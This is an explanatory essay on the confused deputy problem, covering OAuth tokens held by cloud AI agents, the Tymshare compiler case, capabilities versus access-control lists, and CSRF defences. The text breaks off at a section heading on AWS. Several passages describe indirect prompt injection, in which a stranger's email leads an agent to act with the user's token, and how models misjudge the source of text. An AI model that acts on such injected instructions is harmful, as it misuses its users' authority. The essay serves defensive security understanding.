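# The confused deputy problem in cloud-hosted AI agents that act with user credentials

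## How an AI agent comes to hold a user's credentials

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority, because it cannot determine whose authority a request should carry. The best-known early case is a 1970s compiler. Web browsers and services that link online accounts later turned out to have the same weakness. AI agents are the newest case. Many run on a vendor's servers, read a person's email and act on it with that person's permissions, even though the email may come from anyone.

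*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program. Its authority is whatever the system allows it to do, such as reading one mailbox or paying from one bank account. A deputy is a program that acts for others, with its own authority or authority they have lent it. A credential is something, such as a password, that someone presents to prove authority.

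A session cookie is a credential that a website gives the browser when a user logs in. It is a long random string that the browser sends back with every later request to the site, so the user does not have to log in again for each page. The browser does this automatically, whatever caused the request, which makes the cookie an example of what security researchers call ambient authority. An access token plays a similar role between services. It is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission to use someone's account within stated limits.

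### Linking a mailbox

Services once got access to a user's account on another service by asking for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks of this practice. The outside service had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. Users could revoke one service's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all the others too. A break-in at any of these services exposed the account. OAuth, the standard defined in the document, lets users give a service limited access without sharing their password.

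Suppose that a user, Maya, wants a cloud-hosted assistant to deal with her Gmail. OAuth gives the parties names that can mislead a newcomer. Maya is the "resource owner". The "client" is the assistant, meaning the vendor's server and not anything on Maya's desk. Google plays the two remaining parts, since it runs both the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the Gmail service, which accepts them. The usual exchange, the authorization code flow, goes like this:

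1. Maya clicks a button to connect Gmail. The assistant's server sends her browser to Google with a link that contains the assistant's identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address and a value for matching the reply to this request.
2. Google establishes who Maya is. If she has to type her password, she types it on Google's own page, and the assistant never receives it. Google then shows her the permissions and asks whether she agrees.
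3. If she does, Google sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The assistant's server sends the code directly to Google, this time without going through the browser, and proves its own identity, usually with a secret that it shares with Google.
5. Google checks the code, the return address and the assistant's identity. It answers with an access token and a refresh token.
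6. The server attaches the access token to each request it makes to Gmail, and Gmail checks the token before it hands over any mail.

The browser carries only the code, and the tokens travel from one server to the other, because data that passes through a browser may leak to other software there. Exchanging the code for tokens also lets Google verify which application is collecting them.

Access tokens expire soon, after an hour in the specification's own sample response. The refresh token lasts longer. The assistant never sends it to Gmail, only to Google's authorization server, which exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Google tells developers of such applications to store the refresh token for future use. Because the vendor stores Maya's refresh token, she can close her laptop after that one click and the assistant can still open her mailbox next month. On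 the platforms that Luo, Wang and colleagues examined in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, which connect many outside accounts, the vendor's server keeps the token even when the user does everything from a phone.

Maya approved a scope, the list of operations that the token permits. Google offers more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. One allows an application only to send mail, and another allows it to view messages and settings. A third, "gmail.modify", covers reading, composing and sending, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Google classes the scopes that allow reading as "restricted", which brings the heaviest review, and the send-only scope as "sensitive", a less strict class. But Luo and colleagues report that platforms of this type mostly obtain all the permissions an app can grant, and they regard the power to read, send and delete someone's email as practically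 equal to taking over the account.

Even a narrow scope doesn't specify whether the user asked for a particular action. The authorization server defines the possible scopes, and they describe operations, such as sending email. Google offers no scope for sending email only when Maya has asked for it, and Gmail couldn't check that condition because it receives only the request and the token.

Some vendors add their own check at this point. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages, that Google's consent screen mentions sending, and that Claude asks for the user's approval before each such action by default. On business plans, the organisation's owners decide whether members may turn this approval step off. Anthropic's software carries out the check. The token already permits sending, so Google would accept the request whether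 or not the user had approved it.

### What the agent reads

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions in other systems as well as to produce text. NIST, the US standards institute, says such systems can plan and act autonomously in ways that affect the real world. The software around the model contacts Gmail on the model's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the software gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model writes a structured request, such as a search of the mailbox for invoices from March. The software carries out the request with the token attached and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request or its answer.

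Four parties may therefore be involved in a single action: Maya, who set the task; the model, which chose the action; the vendor's software, which holds the credential; and Gmail, which receives the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that this separation brings back the confused deputy problem. The developer of an ordinary mail program decides in advance which operation each click triggers, but an agent's model chooses operations while it runs, based on text that comes partly from strangers. The user may not be watching when it does. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets eligible users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives, though a task pauses if one of its actions needs approval.

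The model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one continuous sequence of text, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). That sequence includes the developer's instructions, Maya's request, the emails, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers divide it with labels that mark each stretch as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. The labels also rank the text, so that system instructions outrank the user's and the model should treat whatever a tool returns as information rather than as commands.

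The ranking exists only because developers trained the model to observe it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) recounts that early models were easy to redirect because they had learned to follow instructions but not which instructions to follow. Current agents learn an explicit order of precedence, but they can still mistake the source of a passage and so give it the wrong rank. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore an order hidden in a web page. It may register that the passage came from a tool, in which case the wording does not matter. Or it may recognise a type of attack from its training, which does not help against a new type. They think that present defences rely mostly on recognising known attacks, and they point to human testers who get past models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

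Instructions are hard to strip out of incoming mail before the model reads it because, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) correctly argues, no ordinary message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. A colleague's email that reads "please move the meeting to Friday" is material to report if Maya asked for a summary of her inbox, but an instruction to follow if she asked the assistant to deal with whatever her colleague needs.

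In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system as its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) observed that earlier work had assumed a direct attacker, and demonstrated the indirect form against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. An indirect attacker needs no account on the system and never has to contact it. The definition in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) emphasizes that the instructions influence the agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it, which is very close to the definition of a confused deputy. The consequences grow with the agent's powers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that when the model also selects tools, hostile text can trigger actions or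 expose private information as well as bias an answer. NIST calls this kind of attack agent hijacking.

Security engineers have solved a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models will probably never have an equally complete remedy. Its reasoning is that a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and that training or labelling adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying mechanism lacks. The article recommends treating the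 model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting what it can do with ordinary controls outside the model. The prediction may prove too strong, but the papers from 2026 still report the weakness.

### Where the token sits

The assistant in Maya's case kept her tokens on its vendor's servers. Anthropic encrypts users' tokens and stores them in what it calls a token vault. Claude's services fetch the tokens to carry out users' requests, and Anthropic deletes them when the user disconnects the service. Maya could also cancel the permission from her Google account, without the vendor's help. According to Anthropic, Claude requests the permissions that a connector (the link between the assistant and an outside service) lists as required. If the connector lists none, Claude requests those that the service's authorization server publishes, which may be broader than the connector needs.

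The token can also stay on the user's device. Anthropic's Desktop Extensions work this way, and so does GWS Connector (2026), a small plugin that keeps Google tokens in the operating system's keychain and sends requests from the user's machine straight to Google. The flow is much the same as Maya's. In Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, the application itself exchanges the code for tokens and later refreshes them. Even with the token stored locally, if the model runs in a data centre, the emails it reads still go there.

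In the third arrangement, a separate company called a token broker stores the tokens and attaches them to the agent's requests, so Maya would depend on a company she may never have heard of. Developers use brokers to avoid building sign-in and token renewal for every outside service. *How to use ChatGPT agents and connectors* (Choubey, 2026) advertises one broker, Composio, which handles both for more than 1,000 applications.

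Where tokens are stored affects how many an attacker can steal at once. Someone who breaks into Maya's laptop gets her tokens, while someone who breaks into a vendor or broker could get the tokens of all its users. However, the vendor or broker can probably protect them better than she can.

### Misuse and theft

A credential held in any of these places can be misused or stolen. It is misused when the program that holds it uses it for the wrong party, and stolen when someone copies it and uses it elsewhere. Only misuse is a confused deputy problem in the strict sense, though an attacker may also get a confused deputy to hand over a token, in which case misuse leads to theft.

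Much of what vendors do to protect stored tokens is meant to prevent theft. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes a careful approach in which the company encrypts refresh tokens, uses them to obtain short-lived access tokens as needed, and discards the access tokens almost immediately after use. The company also keeps all credentials out of the model's input, so an injected instruction has little chance of extracting them. But an injected instruction can still do harm just by getting the model to request a tool call, because the platform will attach the token as it does for Maya. Google then receives a valid token from the right application for an operation that Maya approved.

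Other measures in the same document do address misuse. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside service, and business administrators can limit which addresses an email tool can send to. However, administrators can also relax the confirmation requirements or let the agent read without asking, and reading is enough to bring a stranger's text into the model's input.

How useful a stolen token is to a thief depends on its type. An access token works for anyone who presents it until it expires, unless the service requires further proof. A refresh token stolen from a vendor's server is harder to exploit because the authorization server also requires the vendor's secret. Hardt points out that a vendor who discovers a break-in can change that one secret much faster than it can revoke every token. Desktop applications lack this protection because any secret they have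 is embedded in their code, where Google notes that it can't be treated as a secret. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen access token but do little about misuse, since the platform fetches a new token when it needs one.

Theft and misuse also leave different traces. After a theft, Google's records may show requests from an unfamiliar machine. After misuse, they show the assistant's usual servers performing a permitted operation, so an investigator needs the vendor's own logs, such as Anthropic's record of tool calls and responses, to find out which text the model had read just before.

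## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file

The case that gave the confused deputy its name happened around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) presents it as a "nearly true story", with only inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file for optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record this in a statistics file, STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler now had to write to a directory that the customers running it could not, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write files in the directory that contained it.

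SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing records. Tymshare lost those records as follows:

1. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence, which covered every file in SYSX, and opened BILL.
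4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL. The compiler had permission only because BILL was in the same directory as STAT.

### The repairs that Hardy rejected

The compiler could have checked the file name before using it, but the obvious rules for which names to refuse all had problems. Refusing any name in another directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers wrote the output code before the name SYSX existed, so they could not have included a rule against names in SYSX, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might have wanted output there. Refusing only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX unprotected, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever another one appeared.

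Hardy insists that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Foreseeing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change was not clear. Changing the operating system's general rules for opening files was no easier. Each new clause permitting some category of access made secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

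Another idea is to narrow the licence to cover only STAT. This would have protected the billing records, but a customer could then have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection. The narrower licence would help even less in the version that Rajani, Garg and Rezk give in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). There the compiler itself records what each customer owes, so it must be able to write to the billing file.

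The compiler might also check whether the customer has permission to write to the named file. Alan Karp, a computer security researcher, objects to this kind of repair in a mailing-list thread, *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026). He points out that in many settings, a deputy that learns a requester's permissions may violate policy or even laws such as the American health privacy act.

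In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler "serves two masters". It has the customer's authority because the customer ran it, and Tymshare's because of the licence. It should use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics. But a request to open a file had no field for specifying which authority the compiler was using, and the operating system granted the request if either one was enough.

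Tymshare added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities. With the customer's authority selected, an attempt to open BILL would properly fail. This dealt with the original incident, but some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files, and Hardy saw no obvious way to extend the new call to them. The changes also affected more than one part of the system.

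### Access-control lists and capabilities

Many operating systems protect files with access-control lists. Heiser's lecture *Object Capabilities* (2025) defines such a list as an ordered series of pairs, each consisting of an identity (a user or group) and its permissions. Unix uses a compressed version, with settings for whether a file's owner, a group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. When a program asks to open a file, the system goes down the list until it reaches an entry that allows or denies the operation to the user for whom the program is running.

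The program supplies only a name and an operation, and the system determines whether the program has the authority. This is called ambient authority, and session cookies work the same way. *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay from a project on capability security for the web, explains that the environment adds all possibly relevant authority to each request. Programmers come to treat authority like memory or processor time, which is there when they need it.

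A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. Textbooks often present access-control lists and capabilities as two ways to store the same table, the access matrix. For Tymshare, part of the table would look like this:

| | Customer's own file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler, when that customer runs it | write | write | write |

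An access-control list stores one column of the table with the file, while a capability system stores one row with the program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two are not equivalent. An access-control list is attached to the file and refers to users, so programs need a separate way to refer to the file, usually its name, and anyone can use a name. A capability refers to the file directly, so a program that has no right to the file cannot refer to it. The paper calls this property "no designation without authority" and argues that no system of access-control lists can have it.

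The property would not help much if the operating system searched the compiler's whole row of permissions for any that fitted a request. The compiler must also present the particular capability it is using. Miller and colleagues consider this requirement, which excludes ambient authority, necessary for preventing confused deputies.

In Hardy's reworked example, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write its statistics and the second to write the debugging output, and never needs a file name. The customer can't give the compiler a capability for BILL because they don't have one.

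People refer to files by name, so some program must turn the name into a capability. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this with Unix file descriptors. A descriptor is a number that stands for an open file. A program can get one only by inheriting it or receiving it from another program, so guessing the number does not help. In the slides, a small launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has no more authority than the customer, a request for BILL fails before the compiler is involved.

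Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. He reports that their systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access-control lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. Hardy had an interest in the comparison, since he was a senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system. He also warns that systems that merely added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

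A common objection is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues accept that this is literally true, but describe a way around it. The lender gives the borrower a capability for a forwarding program instead of for the resource itself. The lender can later switch off the forwarding, making the borrower's capability useless.

### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), meaning permission to perform operation *o* on resource *r*, and writes Priv(*p*) for the set of privileges that a principal *p* has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

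1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* exercises (*o*, *r*).

At Tymshare, *U* is the customer, *D* is the compiler, and the privilege is (write, BILL). The definition does not require bad intentions, so a customer who typed the name BILL by accident would also have met all four conditions.

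Read literally, the definition also seems to cover the compiler's normal entries in STAT. The customer can't write to STAT, but the compiler can, and it does so because the customer ran it. Gallo leaves room to exclude such cases by letting a principal's privileges include operations that it may cause another program to perform. A customer who may run the compiler would then have the privilege of causing an entry in the statistics. But the definition can't determine which indirect effects each principal may cause, so someone has to decide.

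Karp prefers a shorter definition, in which a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This excludes the entries in STAT, because the compiler's own code designates that file. The definition still leaves borderline cases, such as one Karp raised in *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025). Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet, and Bob's service tells her which files to update for a given word. If Bob names a wrong file, Alice uses her own permissions to overwrite it. One reply called this more of a type error, meaning that Alice should have accepted only the kind of answer that fitted her question. Alice meets Karp's definition, but she had asked Bob to choose the files.

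### Close's argument against access-control lists

*ACLs Don't* (Tyler Close, 2009) extends Hardy's complaint to access-control lists in general. Close argues that they can't support correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because necessary information is lost when one principal sends a message to another. At Tymshare, the customer sent a file name to the compiler, which passed it to the operating system. The operating system could identify the program that made the request, but not who had chosen the name. Close blames the same loss of information for clickjacking and cross-site request forgery, two kinds of attack on web users. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, rejected the paper.

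Close (2009) also worked through an example on a mailing list for web standards. A photo site and a printing site keep their files with the same storage service, which decides what to allow based on which site sent the request. To print a picture, the photo site asks the printing site for a new job. The printing site creates a file at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address. The photo site then asks the storage service to copy the picture to that address.

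Suppose the printing site instead replies with the address of another picture belonging to the photo site. The storage service receives a request from the photo site to write to one of its own files, so it allows the copy, and the user loses a picture. The printing site had no permission to overwrite that picture, but it caused the photo site to do so by choosing the address.

Ian Hickson, another participant in the discussion, thought the photo site had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked what check it should have made. The site could refuse any address that belongs to one of its own pictures, but this has the same problem as the file-name check in the Tymshare case. The photo site would need an up-to-date list of everything that it may write to but the printing site may not, and any file missing from the list would be exposed.

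Close instead proposes to put an unguessable secret in each file's address and let anyone who knows the address use the file, which makes the address a capability. The sites exchange messages in the same format as before, and the photo site needs no additional check, because the printing site can't reply with an address it doesn't know.

I find Close's argument convincing for systems in which a request carries only the identity of its immediate sender.

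 It is less decisive against a system that adds the missing information to each request, as Tymshare's "hats" did for two authorities.

### What capabilities leave open

Advocates of capabilities sometimes wrote as though capabilities prevented confused deputies altogether. Rajani and colleagues tested this idea mathematically in a very small programming language, in which each memory location has an owner and an attacker can supply part of the program. They analyzed the language under two sets of rules. The access-control rules check a program's authority when it writes to a location. The capability rules are stricter and prevent a program from even obtaining a reference to a location it may not write to.

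They consider a program free of confused deputy attacks if every location that the attacker wants to change meets at least one of these conditions:

- The location's final value is the same whatever code the attacker supplies.
- The attacker could have written the final value there directly.

The compiler fails this test under the access-control rules but passes under the capability rules, because a customer without permission to write to a file can't obtain a reference to it to pass along. Rajani and colleagues call this explicit designation because the attacker supplies the reference.

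Capabilities do not stop attacks in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In the simplest example, a trusted program reads a number from a location the attacker can change and copies it to a location the attacker can't. The program uses the capability as its programmer intended, but the attacker picks the number. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, with the web server as the deputy. In another example, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, and the program writes 41 or 42 depending on that value.

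They prove that capabilities do prevent every attack under their definition if trusted code never has a reference to a protected location. But such code could never update protected data, so Tymshare's compiler could not have kept its statistics. They concede that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Some outside influence is legitimate, since a customer who submits a longer program may properly get a larger bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer "endorse" part of a deputy, which marks it as deliberately acting on someone else's input and exempts it from the test. The programmer must then ensure that the endorsed code writes only proper billing amounts.

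Their alternative to capabilities is provenance tracking. The system labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks the deputy from writing a value with a low label to a protected location. A partial version tracks only direct copying, so it misses the choice between 41 and 42. The full version also tracks the program's decisions and prevents every attack under the definition, apart from whatever the programmer has endorsed. However, it requires more computation while the program runs and blocks some harmless programs.

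Some capability specialists had informally made a similar qualification. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy* reads Miller and colleagues as showing that a deputy is safe if it refers to things only through capabilities, but adds that this restriction is too severe for many normal deputies. The contributor still expects most of them to be safe in practice, though this argument can't prove it.

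Part of the dispute is over what counts as a confused deputy. SQL injection does not fit Karp's definition if the web server itself selects the database and the outsider affects only the content. Gallo maintains that capabilities rule out the classical case, in which a single request leads a deputy to the wrong target. The counterexamples from Rajani and colleagues do not contradict this, because they concern what the deputy writes. Gallo does have a reservation about longer chains of programs, where a program that has collected several capabilities may use one while handling an unrelated request. Checking only that the program holds the capability does not detect the mismatch.

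If an assistant like Maya's had a capability that let it reply only to her accountant, a stranger's email could not redirect the reply, but its text could still influence what the accountant received. For this reason, some newer agent designs also track where instructions and data came from.

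## Cross-site request forgery and the browser as deputy

A web browser is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. It acts for its user and holds the session cookies that prove the user's identity to each website, but it also carries out instructions from every page the user opens. A page can make the browser send a request to a different site, and the browser will often attach the user's cookie for that site.

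Suppose Maya has logged in to her bank and then opens an unrelated page. The page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank's transfer service, with a recipient and an amount already filled in, and a script that submits it. Her browser sends the form to the bank along with her session cookie. The bank recognises the cookie and makes the transfer. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. The attacker misuses Maya's cookie without stealing it or learning its value, and can't see the bank's reply.

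According to MDN's web developer guide *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a site is vulnerable when it changes something in response to a request, it relies only on cookies to establish who sent the request, and an attacker can predict everything else the request must contain.

The roles correspond closely to those in Hardy's story:

| Role | Tymshare | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Party that lacks the authority | Customer | Hostile page |
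| Deputy | Compiler | Browser |
| Principal whose authority the deputy uses | Tymshare | Maya |
| Form the authority takes | Home files license | Session cookie |
| What the first party chooses | File name | Address and contents of the form |
| Program that checks the authority | Operating system | Bank's server |

The browser serves both the page and Maya, just as the compiler served both the customer and Tymshare. In both cases the request has sufficient authority, but the program that checks it cannot determine who chose the target. In *Cookies*, the current text of the cookie standard, Bingler, West and Wilander (2026) trace the problem to ambient authority, because the web address designates a resource while a separate cookie authorizes its use. They suggest putting secrets in addresses instead, much as Close proposed, but warn that this is not a complete solution.

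Browsers allow such requests mainly for historical reasons, according to *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Valsorda, 2025). Forms have been able to send data to other sites since the early days of the web, and some single sign-on systems still depend on cookies being sent with cross-site requests.

Even Google overlooked this problem. In late 2007, a hostile page could make a visitor's browser add a Gmail filter that forwarded the visitor's mail to an attacker. In *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) describe a man who reportedly lost control of his domain name this way, but note that he later repudiated the story.

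### Logging the victim in as the attacker

A forged request can use the attacker's account instead of the victim's. Barth and colleagues drew attention to login CSRF, in which a hostile page submits a site's login form with the attacker's username and password. The site returns a session cookie, which the browser stores. The victim is then using the attacker's account and may not notice.

If a search engine kept a history, the victim's searches would then appear in the attacker's history. At PayPal, a dishonest merchant could log a customer in to the merchant's account just before the customer entered a credit card, and PayPal would add the card to that account. Yahoo, PayPal and Google were vulnerable when the paper appeared. OAuth has variants of the attack.

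Login CSRF is a confused deputy problem, even though attackers have every right to log in to their own accounts, because they have no right to decide which account Maya's browser is logged in to. The browser can change that, and it does so at the page's request, which satisfies Gallo's four conditions. A tool called RequestRodeo removed cookies from requests that one site sent to another, which stopped forged transfers but not forged logins, since a login request doesn't need a cookie.

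### Three defences and a measurement

Websites in 2008 had three main ways to recognise a forged request, and Barth and colleagues found problems with all of them.

The most popular defense was a secret form token, also called a CSRF token (unrelated to an OAuth access token). The bank puts a long random value in each form it serves to Maya and rejects any submission without the right value. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's pages, so the hostile page can't learn the value. Unlike the cookie, the token shows that the request came from a form the bank provided.

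The bank must also tie the token to Maya's session. Otherwise attackers could log in to their own accounts, obtain a valid token and use it in a request from her browser. The server can compute the token from the session identifier with a secret key, so it doesn't have to store a table of tokens. But developers have to protect every relevant form, and they often forgot the login form because no session exists before login. Tokens can also leak. NoForge, a tool that added tokens to web pages automatically, also put them in links to outside sites, which gave those sites the tokens they needed to forge requests.

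The second defence used the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the standard), which contains the address of the page that triggered the request. Under a lenient rule, a site rejects requests with the wrong address but accepts those without the header. An attacker can easily get around this rule by making the browser leave the header out. Facebook's login form had this weakness. A strict rule also rejects requests without the header, but it turns away honest users whose browser or network removes it.

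In the third defence, a site accepts changes only from requests that carry a custom header. Browsers let a page's scripts add this header to requests to their own site, but not to requests to another site. The header arrived intact about 99.9% of the time or more. However, the site had to send every change through a script, which ruled out many ordinary designs, including plain forms.

To find out how many honest users a strict Referer rule would exclude, Barth and colleagues bought 283,945 displays of an advertisement on two advertising networks between 5 and 8 April 2008. They spent $100 on each network and reached 163,767 internet addresses. Each display made the browser send requests to servers in their laboratory, both to the server that had supplied the advertisement and to a different domain, over HTTP and its encrypted version, HTTPS.

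Over HTTP, the Referer header was missing or incorrect for roughly 3–11% of users, too many for most sites to turn away. Over HTTPS, the figure was only 0.05–0.22%. The researchers concluded that network equipment, rather than the browser, usually removed the header, because such equipment can edit HTTP traffic but rarely HTTPS traffic, and because scripts in the browser could often still read the referring page's address when the header was missing. The header was probably removed for privacy, since it was missing more often from requests to a different domain, where it would have revealed what the user had been reading.

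The sample was people who saw advertisements linked to words such as "Game" and "Gardening", and the header disappeared more often on one network than on the other. The exact percentages may therefore not have applied to the whole web, but the difference between HTTP and HTTPS is large enough to support the paper's advice to use strict Referer checks for login forms and HTTPS-only sites.

### The Origin header

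For the longer term, Barth and colleagues proposed a new header, Origin, that would contain only what a site needs to recognise a forgery. An origin consists of the protocol (HTTP or HTTPS), the host name and the port (a number that distinguishes services on one machine). The bank would learn which site a request came from, but not which page Maya was reading or what she had searched for.

The browser would send the Origin header only with POST requests, which forms normally use to submit data, and not when someone followed a link. If it could not determine the origin, it would send "null" instead of omitting the header, so an attacker could not make a new browser look like one that lacked the feature. The bank would reject POST requests from unwanted origins and would have to make sure that GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and images, never changed anything.

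The researchers added the header to WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, with an eight-line patch and wrote the server's check in three lines.

Browsers send the Origin header with POST requests, and the only exceptions Valsorda mentions are some versions from before 2020. To use the header, the server must compare it with its own origin, which it may not know if another machine relays its traffic. A newer header, Sec-Fetch-Site, avoids this problem because the browser makes the comparison. It shows whether a request came from the same origin, from another origin on the same site, from a different site, or directly from the user, for example through a bookmark. All major browsers have supported it since 2023, but they send it only to HTTPS sites and to the user's own machine.

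Valsorda recommends this header as the main defence, with Origin as a fallback. The Go programming language has the same check in its standard library (Go, 2025). In April 2026, Willison, a software developer, replaced the form tokens in his data-publishing program Datasette with a similar check, which let him remove the hidden fields from its forms.

### SameSite cookies and what browsers do by default

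The Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site headers give the server information about where a request came from, and the server decides whether to accept it. The SameSite setting on a cookie instead makes the browser withhold the user's authority. This resembles Tymshare's "hats", except that the browser can't switch to the hostile page's authority, because the page has none at the bank. The browser therefore sends the request without Maya's cookie.

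A website chooses one of three values when it creates a cookie:

- **Strict:** the browser never sends the cookie with a request from another site. If Maya follows a link from her email to the bank, she will at first appear to be logged out.
- **Lax:** the browser sends the cookie when she follows such a link, but not when another site submits a POST form.
- **None:** the browser may send the cookie in all these cases.

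Many developers never set a cookie's SameSite value, so the browser's default matters. Chrome began to treat cookies without one as Lax in 2020. In *Exploring the SameSite cookie attribute for preventing CSRF*, Willison (2021) found documentation that the change had reached all users by August 2020. But Chrome still sent these cookies with POST forms from other sites if the cookies were less than two minutes old, because some login systems needed them. Willison thinks this explains why a CSRF attack on the dating site OkCupid still worked in 2021.

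Microsoft's Edge also adopted the Lax default, according to web.dev's *SameSite cookies explained*. Mozilla enabled it for Firefox 96 and then withdrew it because it broke too many websites. In Mozilla's bug report *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, a developer explains that Firefox treats unmarked cookies as None and that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Willison (2024) says the default broke many sites without the two-minute exception, but that the exception left many attacks possible. The web.dev article lists the default as unsupported in Safari, but a developer writing in WebKit's bug tracker reports that Apple introduced it in iOS 18.

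The written standard goes further than this practice. The IESG, which approves internet standards, approved the revised cookie specification in December 2025. The current text treats unmarked cookies much like Lax ones, though it permits a more lenient mode for recent cookies as a temporary measure. Valsorda judges that the Lax default has "mostly failed", and he doesn't count the existing defaults as effective protection.

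Browsers treat subdomains such as a company's blog and its payment page as one site, so an attacker who takes over the blog can send requests to the payment page with the user's cookies, even if those cookies are marked Strict. MDN therefore recommends SameSite only as an addition to tokens or header checks.

Despite these gaps, CSRF has become less prominent. Barth and colleagues cite a list that put it among the twenty most exploited vulnerabilities of 2007. By 2017 it had dropped out of the top ten published by OWASP, a web security organisation. Willison reports that the drop is credited to web development frameworks, which now protect against CSRF by default.

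### Why agents lack an Origin header

These defences depend on the browser's ability to identify the site that caused a request, so they work less well when an attacker can put content into a page of the trusted site. If a forum lets users post images from any address, an attacker can post one whose address triggers an action on the forum, and the resulting request comes from the forum's own origin. An attacker who inserts a script into the bank's page can read the form tokens and send requests that pass the Origin check. Barth and colleagues exclude such script attacks from what CSRF defences are meant to stop.

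An agent that reads email is closer to this situation than to the one with two separate sites. The browser loads each page from a known address, keeps it apart from other sites' pages and writes the Origin header itself. A language model reads Maya's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and, as Ye and colleagues explain, can mistake the source of a passage. Its next action may depend on any part of the sequence, and the model produces no trustworthy record of which part was decisive. The stranger's email might also influence any explanation the model adds.

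The software around the model could record something coarser, such as whether the input contained any outside text when the model requested an action. For an assistant that handles email, almost every action would meet that condition, including sending the replies Maya wants. A useful check needs to distinguish an action she asked for from one the email induced.

Valsorda points out that requests from programs other than browsers generally need no CSRF protection, since no browser is attaching cookies automatically. But an agent platform also attaches Maya's access token automatically. The ambient authority is now on the vendor's server instead of in her browser, and the request Gmail receives has no header identifying whose text prompted it.

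## Linking accounts to agent platforms

An assistant's vendor holds tokens for all its customers, whereas Maya's browser holds only her own cookies. The vendor's server has to choose the right customer's token for every request and, when someone links a new account, store the new token under the right customer. Cloud companies faced a version of this problem before agent vendors did.

### The external ID at AWS

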